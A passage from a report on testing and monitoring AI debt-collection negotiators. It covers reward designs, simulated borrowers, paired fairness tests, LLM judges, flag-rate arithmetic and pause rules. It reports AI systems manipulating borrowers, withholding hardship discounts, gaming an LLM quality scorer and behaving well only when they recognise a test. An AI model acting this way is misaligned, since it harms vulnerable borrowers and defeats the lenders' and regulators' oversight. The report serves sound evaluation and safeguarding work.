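| By combining all three | 51.4% | 64.5% |

The two methods that pursued a payoff or reward produced more manipulation than the one that looked for a fitting response, but rates were high for all three. The comparison did not include a robot with no emotional strategy.

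The combined system, EmoMAS, can also negotiate debts. After a successful negotiation, it gives more influence to the methods whose recommendations it followed, in proportion to how much it collected, so the more manipulative method would gain influence if it collected more. In the debt simulations, the payoff method did slightly better than the fitting method with GPT-4o-mini but worse with the larger Qwen-7B, so rewarding debt recovery does not always favour the more manipulative method.

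Rewards can also include other goals, such as conversation quality in DebtGPT's training. But when another LLM scores that quality, a system could learn to sound transparent to that LLM without telling consumers about a discount for people who have lost their jobs.

It is less clear whether simply telling a model that its performance depends on collections has the same effect. Zaman and colleagues conclude that such statements do little unless they change the actual payoff, but their results are mixed. In the committee task, the reward existed only in the instructions, yet it had a considerable effect. In the email task, the average effect across all six models was small, but Gemini and Grok responded strongly to a stated performance measure. Lenders should not assume that mentioning recovery targets in a model's instructions is harmless.

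Most models in the bargaining task almost stopped lying once it no longer benefited them, which suggests a remedy. In training, a lender could subtract a penalty from the model's reward whenever a reviewer finds a manipulative tactic. The penalty would have to be large enough to offset the cases that reviewers miss. Hiding the job-loss discount gains the lender $180. If reviewers catch one such case in twenty, the penalty must exceed $3,600 per caught case before honesty becomes the better strategy. If they catch half, it need only exceed $360.

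## Testing before deployment

A lender can test its AI system for unfair terms and manipulative tactics before the system negotiates with any borrower. Because every kind of test misses something, a sensible programme starts with cheap tests that put nobody at risk, and moves towards tests with real borrowers only as the system passes the earlier ones.

| Step | What it can detect | What it cannot detect |
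|---|---|---|
| Checking the offer engine's code | Offers that break the lender's policy | Anything the LLM says |
| Simulated borrowers | Missed hardship, unaffordable plans | How real people would respond |
| Paired tests | Different terms for the same case | Rules that treat everyone alike but hurt one group |
| Tests for tactics | Lies and withheld options in planned situations | Tactics nobody thought to test for |
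| Trials with volunteers | Misunderstanding and unwelcome pressure | The effect of real fear about money |
| Limited release | Real repayments and complaints | Rare faults and slow harm |

### Measuring an unfair concession

Testers have to define a bad result before they look for one. Four measures cover most of what can go wrong with the terms.

The borrower's share of the surplus shows who gained from the deal. In the running example, a settlement of *p* dollars gives the borrower (1,600 − *p*) ÷ 300 of the surplus. Money left after essentials is monthly income minus rent, food, other necessities and the new instalment. Testers have to list the rights a borrower gives up, since these have no obvious dollar value. For example, a borrower might accept a disputed balance as correct, or make a small payment on a very old debt, which in some places restarts the period in which the lender can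 sue. The policy gap is the agreed amount minus the lowest amount the lender's policy allowed that borrower.

Suppose the borrower who lost a job now has part-time work and $150 a month left after essentials.

| Settlement | Borrower's share | Left each month | Rights given up | Policy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,580 over 20 months | 7% | $71 | None | $180 |
| $1,400 over 4 months | 67% | −$200 | None | $0 |
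| $1,400 over 14 months, if the borrower accepts the balance as correct | 67% | $50 | Disputing the debt | $0 |

All three deals have a fault, and no single measure finds it in every case.

The borrower's share of the surplus is the weakest measure of fairness, because a borrower can get a poor deal without being treated unfairly. Testers also need to know the borrower's limit to calculate the share, and they know it only in a simulation. The share is still useful for comparing versions of a system. If an update cuts the borrower's average share from 40% to 15%, the system has started to bargain harder.

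Calculating the policy gap requires only the facts of the account and the lender's rules, so a program can find the best permitted deal for each borrower almost instantly. The best deal may be the one with the lowest total for one borrower and the lowest instalment for another, so the testers have to record which each borrower needs.

They should also count the borrowers who have a gap instead of averaging the gaps. If an LLM that sets its own terms charges half of its borrowers $180 too much and the other half $180 too little, the average gap is zero.

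### Building a simulated borrower

A simulated borrower is a model or script that plays a consumer with a given budget, history and manner. Making one realistic takes a lot of work. To create the 11,000 borrowers in DebtBench, Yang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to real debt records, generated 100,000 artificial profiles from it and matched each real borrower to the most similar artificial one. They then used LLMs to add a reason for the late payment and plausible figures for income and assets.

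The researchers based each simulated borrower's temperament on real conversations, from which an LLM inferred the person's character, emotions, resilience and way of speaking. Most people in debt have far less knowledge of consumer law and interest rates than an LLM, so each profile limits what the borrower understands about the law, money and credit records. A short life story, such as a failed investment or a relative's illness, connects these details.

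The simulated borrowers can use eight strategies, including vague answers, complaints and "false compliance", or agreeing to pay without planning to. False compliance is a useful test because a system that counts agreements as successes will look successful even when the borrower never pays.

One step in the method may make the simulated borrowers too easy to deal with. An LLM checks whether each borrower's behavior in a trial conversation fits the assigned profile. If it doesn't, the LLM changes the profile rather than the dialogue, according to the paper's appendix. So if the model plays an angry borrower too calmly, the LLM may rewrite the profile to describe a calmer person.

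To test whether its system detects hidden hardship, a lender can give each simulated borrower a fact and a rule about when to reveal it. For example, one group says immediately that they have lost their jobs, a second says only that their shifts have stopped, and a third mentions the job loss only if asked about work. Suppose the system offers the $1,400 settlement to 98% of the first group, 80% of the second and 30% of the third. The lender would learn that its system recognises job losses well enough but rarely asks about them. Requiring the system to ask could fix this.

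When an LLM plays the borrower in a test, testers should keep the borrower's budget in ordinary code. Otherwise the LLM may agree to a plan that the borrower can't afford, and testers could not tell whether the collector or the simulation was at fault.

### How well simulations match people

Yang and colleagues asked 20 people with experience in the financial industry to compare 200 simulated conversations with real ones. Their average ratings for realism and for consistency with the profile were between 3.9 and 4.2 out of 5. They judged how the conversations read, which is easier to imitate than a real borrower's decision to accept or refuse the same terms. The simulated borrowers' incomes also never change, so a plan that passes the test could still fail when a real borrower gets fewer shifts one month.

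Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared simulated customers with people more directly in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people work through 165 airline and shopping customer service tasks with an AI agent, then gave the same tasks to 31 models playing the customer. They scored each model from 0 to 100 on how closely its conduct, results and ratings matched those of people. The best model scored 76.0, while people compared with one another scored 92.7.

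The models were too cooperative. They gave all their information at the start, seldom seemed unsure, and changed course without comment when the agent made a mistake, whereas people would object. A simulated borrower with these habits would mention a job loss in the first sentence, so a system could pass the test and then miss the job losses that real borrowers mention late or not at all. Using a stronger model may not help. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5, slightly below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash, and four models trained specifically to imitate people scored lower than both.

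Simulations can also make a system look worse than it is. In *Lost in Simulation*, an agent that had failed every simulated run of the hardest shopping tasks succeeded in 30.8% of attempts with Americans. But on tasks it had completed in 60% of simulated runs, it succeeded with only 39.0% of people. Part of this pattern may be chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks using only five simulated runs each. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the simulated customer raised the same agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. A lender comparing two versions of its system should therefore use the same simulated borrowers for both, then repeat the comparison with borrowers played by another model.

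The simulation was also less accurate for some groups. Its success rates differed from those of real people by an average of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

The people in both studies were acting out instructions too. They had no money at stake, so even a simulation that matched them perfectly might not match someone who is afraid of eviction.

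Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, suggest treating negotiations between AI agents as informative about human negotiations but not interchangeable with them. Researchers can run a large simulation and use a small human sample to correct it. Suppose 10,000 simulated borrowers overpay by an average of $20. The lender then recruits 200 people to play 200 of the same borrowers. The people overpay by $45 on average, and their simulated counterparts by $22. Adding the $23 difference to the original $20 gives a corrected estimate of $43.

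Vaccaro and Curhan also point out that AI agents can keep an assigned personality throughout a negotiation, while people change with fatigue and emotion. That consistency helps an experimenter isolate a cause, but it is a drawback for a lender testing whether its system wears people down, because a simulated borrower may never get tired.

### Paired tests and sample sizes

A paired test runs two cases that are identical except for one attribute, such as the borrower's age, and compares the terms offered. The lender first has to decide the smallest difference it wants to detect. For example, it might choose 3 percentage points of discount, or $60 on a $2,000 debt, where discounts have a standard deviation of 10 points.

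If the lender compares two separate groups of borrowers, the number it needs in each is:

*n* = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² ÷ 3² ≈ 175

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 points (80% power). The whole test takes 350 calls.

Pairing removes much of the variation, because both calls in a pair involve the same debt, budget and story. If the two discounts have a correlation of 0.6, the variance of the difference between them is 2 × 10² × (1 − 0.6) = 80, and the calculation becomes:

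*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 80 ÷ 3² ≈ 70 pairs

That is 140 calls instead of 350. Detecting smaller differences takes many more pairs, about 630 for a gap of 1 point.

A test that finds no difference does not prove equal treatment. If 70 pairs show an average difference of zero, a true difference of up to 2.1 points either way, or $42 on a $2,000 debt, is still plausible. A lender that runs ten independent tests, each for a different attribute, also has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm even if the system treats everyone alike. Lowering the false-alarm rate for each test to 0.5% largely solves this, but raises the number of pairs needed to about 120 per attribute.

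The same borrower may get different terms on two identical calls. In the FCA's *Summary of Feedback Received on the Engagement Paper proposing AI Live Testing* (2025), almost all respondents pointed out that AI systems can give different results for identical inputs. Running each case several times and averaging the results reduces this noise. But running one borrower's case 70 times shows only how the system treats that borrower, so it can't replace testing 70 different borrowers.

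Paired tests work well for a name or an age, which the tester can change without affecting the rest of the call. Dialect is harder to test because it affects every sentence, and models imitate some dialects poorly, so the lender should recruit people who speak them. Even a perfect paired test would miss some unfairness. For example, a lender that accepts only an employer's letter as proof of a job loss treats everyone the same, but casual workers will find that letter much harder to get.

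### Tests for manipulative tactics

Good terms can hide bad conduct, so a lender has to test the system's messages as well as the terms it agrees to. Qian and colleagues found that people and GPT-4o reached similar results by trading very differently.

A lender can test a system by varying its instructions. Zaman and colleagues combined five versions of the instructions with three levels of incentive and three of difficulty to make 45 conditions. A lender could test the system with its real instructions, then again with an added sentence saying that the system's performance depends on recoveries. If the system starts inventing deadlines, the lender knows that a small edit by a manager could cause harm. The tests must use the complete system that borrowers will deal with, because a model's honesty in one task is weak evidence of how it will behave in another.

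Testers can also check how the system responds to signs of distress. Two simulated borrowers have the same conversation until the third turn, when one mentions an eviction notice. The system should respond by explaining the hardship terms or offering to transfer the borrower to a person. Testers can count how many times it asks for money after that turn in each conversation and compare the first payments it proposes. A larger first payment for the borrower who mentioned the eviction notice would suggest that the system is exploiting that borrower's fear.

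The simplest test is to ask the system whether there is a cheaper option. Testers should ask this both when one exists and when none does, because otherwise a system that always answers yes would pass. Zaman and colleagues designed a sales task in which fixed rules compared each of the seller's answers with the product's record and classified it as accurate, misleading or false. A lender could use the same method to check answers about the offer's expiry date, the consequences of a missed payment and the right to speak to a person.

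Each test case needs a version in which the borrower does not ask about an available option, so that testers can check whether the system lists it anyway. Tests that rely on direct questions do not show what happens to borrowers who never ask.

Testers need many calls to detect rare false statements, such as invented deadlines. If they find no invented deadlines in 300 calls, they can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. If they find none in 3,000 calls, they can be equally confident that it is below 0.1%. At a rate of 0.1%, a lender that holds 100,000 conversations a month could still give 100 borrowers an invented deadline.

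The model's developer may have run its own tests. Google released some of the results from Akbulut and colleagues earlier, in the documentation for Gemini 3 Pro. A lender can use such results to choose a supplier, but they do not cover debt collection or the lender's own instructions.

### How far to trust an LLM judge

People can't read thousands of test calls, so lenders will probably use an LLM judge, a language model that scores transcripts against written criteria. Yang and colleagues checked their judge, DeepSeek-V3, on 200 conversations. The judge and five people with financial experience independently scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for the borrower's satisfaction, emotional support and clear communication.

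The human annotators' agreement with one another was 0.566, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, if two people answered a yes-or-no question about each call and each said yes half the time, they would agree on 50% of calls by chance, and a score of 0.566 would mean they agreed on about 78%. If people differ this much, there is no exact human standard for the judge to match.

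About 73% of the judge's scores were within one standard deviation of the human scores, but the paper does not make clear which standard deviation it used. If it was that of the differences between the judge's scores and the human scores, the result means little, because about 68% of values in any normal distribution fall within one standard deviation of the mean. If it was that of the five annotators' scores, the judge scored roughly as a sixth annotator would.

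This level of agreement is enough to choose which transcripts people should read first and to compare averages over hundreds of calls when the difference is large, but not to decide whether one borrower was treated fairly. DebtGPT's small gain in satisfaction over the model it was trained from also shows very little. Averaging over many conversations removes most random error, but it would not remove a consistent preference for a certain style.

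LLM judges can overrate agents as well. Zhou and colleagues compared models' ratings with those of people who had used the agent, and found that GPT-5.1 overestimated the overall score by 18% of the rating scale. Fixed rules for checking task completion also missed much of what people cared about.

Yang and colleagues did not validate any score for deception, so a lender would have to validate its judge separately for each deceptive tactic. Suppose the system withheld a hardship option in 20 of 1,000 calls, and the judge catches 80% of those calls and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It would flag 16 of the 20 faulty calls and miss four. It would also flag 49 calls without the fault, so three-quarters of its flags would be wrong. People can easily read the 65 flagged transcripts, and should also read a random sample of the rest.

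The lender can estimate what share of faults the judge finds by planting faults in test transcripts. Testers take transcripts in which the system explained every option, delete one option from some of them, and count how many of the deletions the judge finds. Real faults may be harder to spot than planted ones. For withheld options, software can compare the transcript with the list of terms the borrower qualified for, which is more reliable than asking a judge for an opinion.

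### Models that recognise a test

Capable models can sometimes detect that they are being tested, and a system that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass and then mistreat borrowers. Simulated borrowers offer many clues that a conversation is a test. *Lost in Simulation* found that simulated customers were more polite than people and asked more questions. Round numbers and invented account records could also reveal a test.

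A lender can check whether a model can tell tests from real conversations by asking it to sort 100 transcripts, half real and half simulated. A score of about 50 is no better than guessing. A score of 95 shows that the tests are easy to recognise, although it does not prove that the system behaves differently in them.

Testers can improve the tests by making them more realistic. They can use the same phone lines and account software as real calls, and begin with real borrowers' recorded words after removing personal details. The recorded words work only for the opening, because once the system says something new, the borrower's next recorded reply may make no sense. The only full check is to compare how the system behaves in tests with how it behaves on live calls. Some organisations that responded to the FCA warned that a model's real behaviour can differ greatly from the behaviour its testers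 validated.

### Trials with people

Before releasing the system, a lender can pay volunteers to negotiate with it. They should include people who have been behind on bills, and each should receive a budget and a bonus that depends on the deal. Afterwards, the testers ask the volunteers what the plan costs in total, what happens if they miss a payment and whether a cheaper option existed, because a borrower who cannot answer these questions has not really agreed to the terms, even if the terms are fair.

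Tests with volunteers can reveal confusing explanations and pressure that a simulated borrower would ignore, but not how people behave when the debt is their own. A lender could invite real borrowers to take part, but someone who owes it money may not feel free to refuse. One safeguard is to promise participants either the terms they reach with the AI or the best terms the lender's policy allows, whichever are better for them.

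The next step is a limited release, in which the lender assigns a small random share of borrowers to the system and the rest to its usual collectors. This is the first test of whether people keep to their plans, and it needs a large sample. Suppose 70% of borrowers complete their plans with human collectors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 65%, the lender needs almost 1,400 borrowers in each group. A release to 100 people would reliably detect only a much larger fall. If the plans last twelve months, the lender must also wait at least that long to compare completion rates.

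### Supervised trials in Britain

A regulator can observe a firm's trial of an AI system. The FCA began working with the first group of firms in its AI Live Testing scheme in October 2025. According to the FCA, the group includes the banks NatWest, Monzo and Santander and the lender Gain Credit, and the applications under test include debt resolution. "Debt resolution" could cover anything from explaining options to agreeing to a repayment plan.

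The FCA (2026) later chose eight more firms, including Barclays and Experian, which started testing in April 2026 and are due to finish by the end of the year. Their projects include credit score information and payments made by AI agents. Advai, a London company that tests AI systems, helps the firms with evaluation and live monitoring. The regulator plans to publish its evaluation in the first quarter of 2027, so it is too early to say whether supervision finds faults that firms would have missed.

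Taking part in the FCA's scheme does not certify that a firm's AI is safe. The FCA's *FS25/5* page describes the goal as giving firms the confidence to deploy AI in ways that help growth and consumers. Such a scheme may attract firms that already test carefully, but not those with the worst practices.

Respondents to the original proposal asked how good a system has to be before release. Some asked whether 90% accuracy is enough or 95% is needed, and whether a system must match human staff or clearly outperform them. One firm said people tend to expect AI to be nearly perfect, even when it already does better than a human reasonably could.

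The FCA has declined to write rules specific to AI, so British lenders have to choose many of their own thresholds. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026) advises firms to compare their systems with the regulator's examples of good and poor practice and be ready to show evidence.

### A release rule

A lender should write down its thresholds before it sees any results. Otherwise, managers who have already paid for the system may decide that whatever it scored is good enough. Zaman and colleagues similarly recorded their predictions for the email task before running it. A lender's rule might look like this, though the exact numbers are debatable.

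| Measure | Threshold for release | Minimum test |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible borrowers who miss better terms under the policy | Below 1%, with 95% confidence | 1,000 simulated calls, with at most 4 failures |
| Plans that cost more than the borrower has left after essentials | None | Every simulated agreement |
| Rights given up without a clear explanation | None | Every simulated agreement |
| False answers to direct questions | Below 0.1%, with 95% confidence | 3,000 answers, with no failures |
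| Difference in discount between groups | 95% confidence range entirely within 3 points either way | 150 pairs for each attribute |
| Planted faults that the LLM judge finds | At least 90% | 200 altered transcripts |
| Volunteers who can state the total cost | At least 90% | 200 people |

The table requires 150 pairs instead of 70 because showing that a difference is small takes more data than detecting a large one. A system that treated both groups identically would fail this rule about 40% of the time with 70 pairs, but about 3% of the time with 150.

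Whether a system should have to beat human collectors depends on the measure. If collectors forget the job-loss discount for 5% of eligible borrowers, the lender should not accept the same rate from an AI system, because a programmer could prevent nearly all of those errors. Human performance is a more sensible standard for completed plans, because nobody knows what rate is achievable. For instance, the limited release could continue only while the system's completion rate stays within 5 percentage points of the collectors' rate.

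The rule also has to cover repeated attempts. If an unsafe system has a 5% chance of passing by luck, it has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five attempts. The lender should limit the number of attempts and, after a failure, find the cause, fix it and test again with new borrowers, since engineers may have adjusted the system to suit the old ones.

A pass applies only to the version the lender tested. Respondents to the FCA warned that suppliers continuously update large models in ways their users cannot see. The lender should either use a fixed version or have a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of updates. It should also repeat the tests whenever the model, the instructions or the hardship policy changes.

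## Monitoring after deployment

A system that passes every test before deployment can still mistreat borrowers a year later. Real borrowers describe their trouble in ways that no simulated borrower did. The supplier updates the model, managers edit the instructions, and commercial targets change. For example, a lender short of cash in December may ask its engineers to bring in more first payments before the year ends.

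Harm can also grow while the software stays the same. Suppose a system misses one job loss in twenty, and 2% of borrowers have lost a job. If a large local employer closes and that share rises to 10%, the system will miss five times as many job losses at the same error rate.

Many firms seem unprepared to monitor AI systems after deployment. Wraight (2026), in *Data Quality for AI Governance*, reports that Britain's FCA found weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring, with governance lagging behind the use of AI. The finding covers financial firms in general, so lenders that collect debts may do better or worse.

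### What to record about each call

A transcript can show that a borrower agreed to pay $1,580, but not that the lender's policy would have allowed $1,400. An auditor needs six kinds of record for each call.

| Record | What an auditor can find out |
|---|---|
| Audio or transcript | What the borrower and the system said |
| Versions of the model, instructions and offer engine | Which other borrowers dealt with the same software |
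| Facts the system noted and offers available | The best terms open to this borrower |
| Offers made, in order | Whether the system held back better terms |
| Reason for any handoff, and how it ended | Whether the borrower reached a person |
| Later payments | Whether the borrower could keep to the plan |

Together, these records help locate a fault. If the borrower mentions a job loss in the transcript but the noted facts omit it, the LLM failed to record it. If the facts include it but $1,400 is not among the available offers, the engine lacks the rule. If $1,400 was available but the system never mentioned it, the LLM failed to present it. The firm has to save the list of available offers at the time of the call, because its policy may have changed by the time anyone checks.

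The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, so monitoring cannot rely on that reasoning as the only record.

The firm should also make later edits to its records detectable. Software can calculate a short code from each record and the previous record's code, and send the latest code to an outside party every day. Altering an old record would change every later code, so the codes would no longer match the outside copy.

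### Privacy and retention

Storage is so cheap that firms have little financial reason to delete anything. An hour of audio at ordinary telephone quality takes up about 29 megabytes, so the 230 hours of talk that Nutun estimated for one day would fill less than 7 gigabytes.

Keeping call recordings creates a risk to borrowers that is much larger than the cost of storage. Borrowers explain late payments by talking about illness, divorce and relatives' money, and a leak of 315,000 recordings in India exposed such calls. A recording could also help a fraudster imitate the borrower's voice.

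Deleting all records quickly would also hurt borrowers. Someone repaying $1,580 over 20 months may learn of the cheaper settlement only near the end. If the lender deletes its records after a year, the evidence will be gone by then.

A reasonable compromise is to keep different records for different periods, subject to any legal minimum. For example, a lender could delete most audio after six months, replace names and account numbers in the transcripts with codes, and keep those transcripts until a year after the repayment plan ends. Records of offers and payments contain less private detail and could be kept longer. The lender would not delete records of any call while it is the subject of a complaint or investigation.

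Once a lender deletes the audio of a call, reviewers can no longer hear a mocking tone or check the transcript for errors. Keeping the audio of a small random sample of calls for longer would reduce this problem. A transcript can also identify a borrower after names are removed, for example by mentioning an illness, and reviewers may need that detail if it is why the borrower qualified for hardship terms. The lender should therefore limit who can open transcripts and log each time someone does.

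### How many flags are right

Suppose an AI negotiator makes 1,000,000 calls and uses a manipulative tactic in 1,000 of them. An LLM judge screens every transcript. It catches 90% of the manipulative calls and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

*correct flags* = 0.9 × 1,000 = 900

*false alarms* = 0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990

*share of flags that are right* = 900 ÷ 10,890 ≈ 8%

Most flags are wrong because honest calls outnumber manipulative ones by 999 to 1. Cutting the share of honest calls wrongly flagged from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share of correct flags to 47%, while catching 99% of manipulative calls instead of 90% would raise it only to 9%.

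The screen is still useful because a flagged call is about 80 times as likely to be manipulative as a call chosen at random. If each transcript takes four minutes to read, five employees could review all 10,890 flagged calls in about a month (726 hours in total).

The share of correct flags also depends on how common manipulation is. If manipulation became ten times as common, 48% of flags would be correct with the same judge. A sudden rise in the share of flags that readers confirm is therefore a warning sign that manipulation may have increased.

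#### Adding a second screen

A second screen can check the flagged calls before people read them. Suppose it confirms 90% of the manipulative calls it receives and wrongly confirms 10% of the honest ones. If it tends to make the same mistakes as the first screen, it might wrongly confirm half of the honest calls, and people would then read five times as many of them. A lender could instead run both screens on every call and read any call that either one flags. The last row below assumes that the two screens are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated.

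| Arrangement | Manipulative calls flagged | Honest calls flagged | Flags that are right | Manipulative calls missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One screen | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | 100 |
| Second screen checks the flags | 810 | 999 | 45% | 190 |
| Second screen repeats many of the first one's mistakes | 810 | 4,995 | 14% | 190 |
| Either screen can flag a call | 990 | 19,880 | 5% | 10 |

Screening the flagged calls a second time saves reviewers most of the reading but almost doubles the number of manipulative calls that nobody sees. The second screen should work differently from the first, since two language models may misread the same joke or sarcastic borrower. The software check described earlier, which looks for withheld options, would be a good choice, though it could not recognise shaming.

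People can also choose which flags to read first. If they have time for only 2,000 of the 10,890, a random selection would include about 165 manipulative calls. They would probably find more by starting with calls in which the borrower mentioned eviction or accepted worse terms than the policy allowed. They should still read some flags at random, or they will keep finding the faults they already expect.

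A lender can also screen calls as they happen. Monitoring can prevent harm by triggering automated safeguards or human review, according to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026). In a debt call, the software could block a message containing an invented deadline before the borrower hears it. If it transferred every flagged call to a person, staff would have to take 10,890 calls. At ten minutes each, those calls would take 1,815 hours, much longer than reading the transcripts later.

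Rates of problems such as manipulation depend on which calls the firm counts. If the system manipulated the borrower in 1,000 of a million calls, the rate is one in 1,000. But if 800,000 of those calls ended before anyone discussed money, the rate among the remaining calls is one in 200.

### Estimating what the screen misses

Reviewers can look for manipulative calls the screen missed by reading a random sample of the unflagged calls. In the example, however, only 100 of the 989,110 unflagged calls are manipulative, so a sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none of them.

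Random samples are useful for finding common faults but measure rare ones poorly. Finding no manipulative calls in a random sample of those the screen passed would show, with 95% confidence, only that the screen had missed fewer than about 3,000. A screen that found 900 manipulative calls and missed 3,000 would be catching less than a quarter of them.

Readers can learn more from calls that the judge scored just below the threshold for a flag. Suppose 10,000 such calls contain 60 of the 100 missed cases. Readers who checked a random 1,000 of them would find about six, which would suggest that the threshold is too high. This sample would not help them find missed cases among calls that the judge scored as harmless.

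Another method is to compare the results of two screens that work differently. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by catching, marking and releasing some, then counting the marked fish in a second catch. Suppose people confirm 900 manipulative calls from one screen and 800 from another, with 720 on both lists. The first screen found 720 of the second one's 800, or 90%. That implies a total of 900 ÷ 0.9 = 1,000 manipulative calls, of which both screens missed 20.

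The estimate is too low if both screens find mainly the obvious cases. If they shared 780 calls instead of 720, the first screen would seem to catch 97.5%, and the estimated total would fall to 923. The estimate would leave out the subtle cases that neither screen can detect.

A lender can also test its screen on cases that people found without it. AISI did this with a monitor meant to detect AI models cheating in AISI's evaluations. Staff checked the monitor against examples they had identified by hand, and AISI treated the monitor's counts of cheating as lower bounds because it might still have missed some.

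A lender can get similar examples from complaints. If it upholds 50 complaints about manipulation and the screen had flagged 35 of those calls, the screen caught 70% of them, and its true catch rate for such calls is plausibly between about 56% and 81%. But borrowers complain about what they notice. They may report a rude call but not an option they were never told about, so the screen could do well on complaints and still miss most calls with withheld options.

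Human readers also make mistakes, especially when more than nine in ten flags are false alarms and they expect the next to be false too. A supervisor can test them with planted faults, as testers do with an LLM judge.

### What happens to borrowers afterwards

Some harm leaves no trace in the conversation, so a lender also has to follow what happens to the account.

The simplest outcome to follow is the share of repayment plans that borrowers break within 90 days, and even that is easy to miscalculate. Suppose a growing lender has made 10,000 plans. Only 4,000 are at least 90 days old, and borrowers broke 800 of those within 90 days. They have also broken 600 of the newer plans. Dividing all 1,400 broken plans by 10,000 gives 14%, which is too low because the newer plans have not had a full 90 days to fail. The correct figure uses only the older plans and is 800 ÷ 4,000 = 20%.

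A completed plan can still do harm if the borrower paid by missing rent or taking out another loan. Whether the borrower falls behind again, on this debt or another, is a better guide than completion. A lender can see its own accounts and perhaps a credit report, but not a loan from a relative. The lender could phone a random sample of borrowers three months after a deal and ask what they gave up to pay, though those in the worst trouble may be the least likely to answer.

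Complaints are useful mainly when the lender compares complaint rates over time or between versions of the system. A fall in complaints may mean that the system treats people better, or only that the complaints page has become harder to find.

Requests to speak to a person also need careful counting. Suppose 1,000 borrowers ask for a person, and the system refuses 100 and puts 900 in a queue, where 200 give up before anyone answers. A lender that logs a transfer when a call joins the queue would report that it met 90% of requests, although only 70% of the 1,000 borrowers spoke to a person. Engineers who try to keep more calls within the automated system have a reason to prefer the 90% figure.

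In Britain, the FCA has reviewed how firms monitor outcomes under the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to aim for good results for retail customers. According to *From AI innovation to consumer outcomes*, a page from the CCTA, a trade association for consumer lenders, the FCA would start with firms' 2025 board reports and then ask selected firms for more information, including how they used AI in monitoring. Investment Week's *FCA flags weak customer outcome focus in firms' monitoring frameworks* (2026) reports that some firms' monitoring was not clearly focused on customer outcomes or the risk of harm. Starting from board reports may understate the problem, because firms cannot report harm they have not measured.

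### Comparing groups without records of race

A lender should compare terms and outcomes across groups, but it often does not know its borrowers' race. American law generally prevents lenders from asking about race in applications for consumer credit other than mortgages. They can estimate it from surnames and addresses with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding:

*P*(group given surname and place) is proportional to *P*(group given surname) × *P*(place given group)

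Suppose 60% of people with a borrower's surname belong to group A and 40% to group B. The borrower's neighbourhood is home to 2 in every 10,000 members of group A and 8 in every 10,000 of group B. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for A and 0.4 × 8 = 3.2 for B, so the chance that the borrower belongs to group A is 1.2 ÷ (1.2 + 3.2), or 27%.

The method is least accurate where groups share many surnames and live in the same areas. Its errors can make a difference in terms between groups look smaller or larger than it is. For example, suppose a lender uses only addresses and has 1,000 borrowers in each of two neighbourhoods. Group A makes up 80% of the first neighbourhood and 20% of the second.

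The system could be unfair in two ways. It might respond to a trait of the borrowers, such as dialect, so that members of group A overpay by an average of $40 and members of group B by $10, wherever they live. Or it might respond to their address, so that everyone in the first neighbourhood overpays by $40 and everyone in the second by $10.

| | Terms depend on the group | Terms depend on the address |
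|---|---|---|
| True gap between the groups | $30 | $18 |
| Estimate from assigning everyone to their neighbourhood's larger group | $18 | $30 |
| Estimate from counting each borrower partly in both groups | $10.80 | $18 |
| Estimate from scaling up the first estimate to correct for wrong assignments | $30 | $50 |

No method gives the right answer in both cases, and the lender does not know which case applies. It could find out by having an independent auditor ask a random sample of borrowers their race. If members of groups A and B in the same neighbourhood overpay by the same amount, the address is the likely cause. Some borrowers will decline to answer, and they may differ from those who do.

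It seems fair for a lender to compare only borrowers who had lost a job, since they qualify for the same discount, but reviewers need to identify the job losses from a sample of the recordings themselves. This is because the system's own records leave out everyone whose job loss it missed. If the system misses more job losses in group A, a comparison based on those records will hide that fault.

Some checks do not require data on race. A lender can test whether borrowers get worse terms when the speech recognition software gives their words lower confidence scores. It can also compare terms by age or preferred language, which it may already have on file.

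### A comparison group served by people

Suppose the share of broken plans rises from 20% to 25% over a winter. The cause could be a software update, higher heating bills or a new kind of customer. A lender can help separate these explanations by continuing to send a small random share of borrowers to human collectors. If broken plans rise by the same amount in both groups, the update is probably not the cause. The Chinese trial described earlier could detect lasting effects because the lender randomly assigned borrowers to human or AI callers.

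A computer should assign each borrower to the AI or to staff before anyone contacts them. The lender then has to count borrowers in the group they started in, even if the AI later transfers them to a person. Suppose 10,000 borrowers start with the AI. It finishes 9,000 of the cases, and 18% of those repayment plans break. Staff take over the other 1,000 cases, which are harder, and 40% of those plans break. Overall, 20.2% of plans break in the group that started with the AI. If 19% break in the group that started with staff, counting only the cases the AI finished would make it look better than staff, even though a larger share of plans broke in its group.

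The comparison group can be small if the lender can wait for results. If a lender sets up 20,000 new repayment plans a month and assigns 5% of borrowers to human negotiators, the human group gains 1,000 plans a month. If borrowers break about 20% of plans, the lender can measure the difference in break rates between the groups to within about 2.5 percentage points after one month and 0.7 points after a year.

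Assigning some borrowers to human collectors for comparison has drawbacks. Human collectors cost more, and if the AI is better, the borrowers assigned to people get worse treatment. The human group is also a poor standard if its collectors are harsh or overworked. But a lender needs some human collectors anyway to take transfers, and without a comparison it may never learn whether borrowers get worse treatment from the AI or from people. Borrowers who start with the AI should still be able to ask for a person.

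### When to pause the system

A lender should choose its triggers for a pause in advance, like its thresholds for release. The table gives an example.

| Signal | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Offer outside the lender's policy | One confirmed case | Return to the last version that passed its tests |
| Threat of arrest | One confirmed case | Stop calls from that version |
| Missing call records | More than 0.1% of a day's calls | Stop calls until recording works |
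| Eligible borrowers who miss better terms | More than 1% in a month | Send every borrower a full list of options and review past deals |
| Plans broken within 90 days | 5 points above the human group | Send new borrowers to staff |
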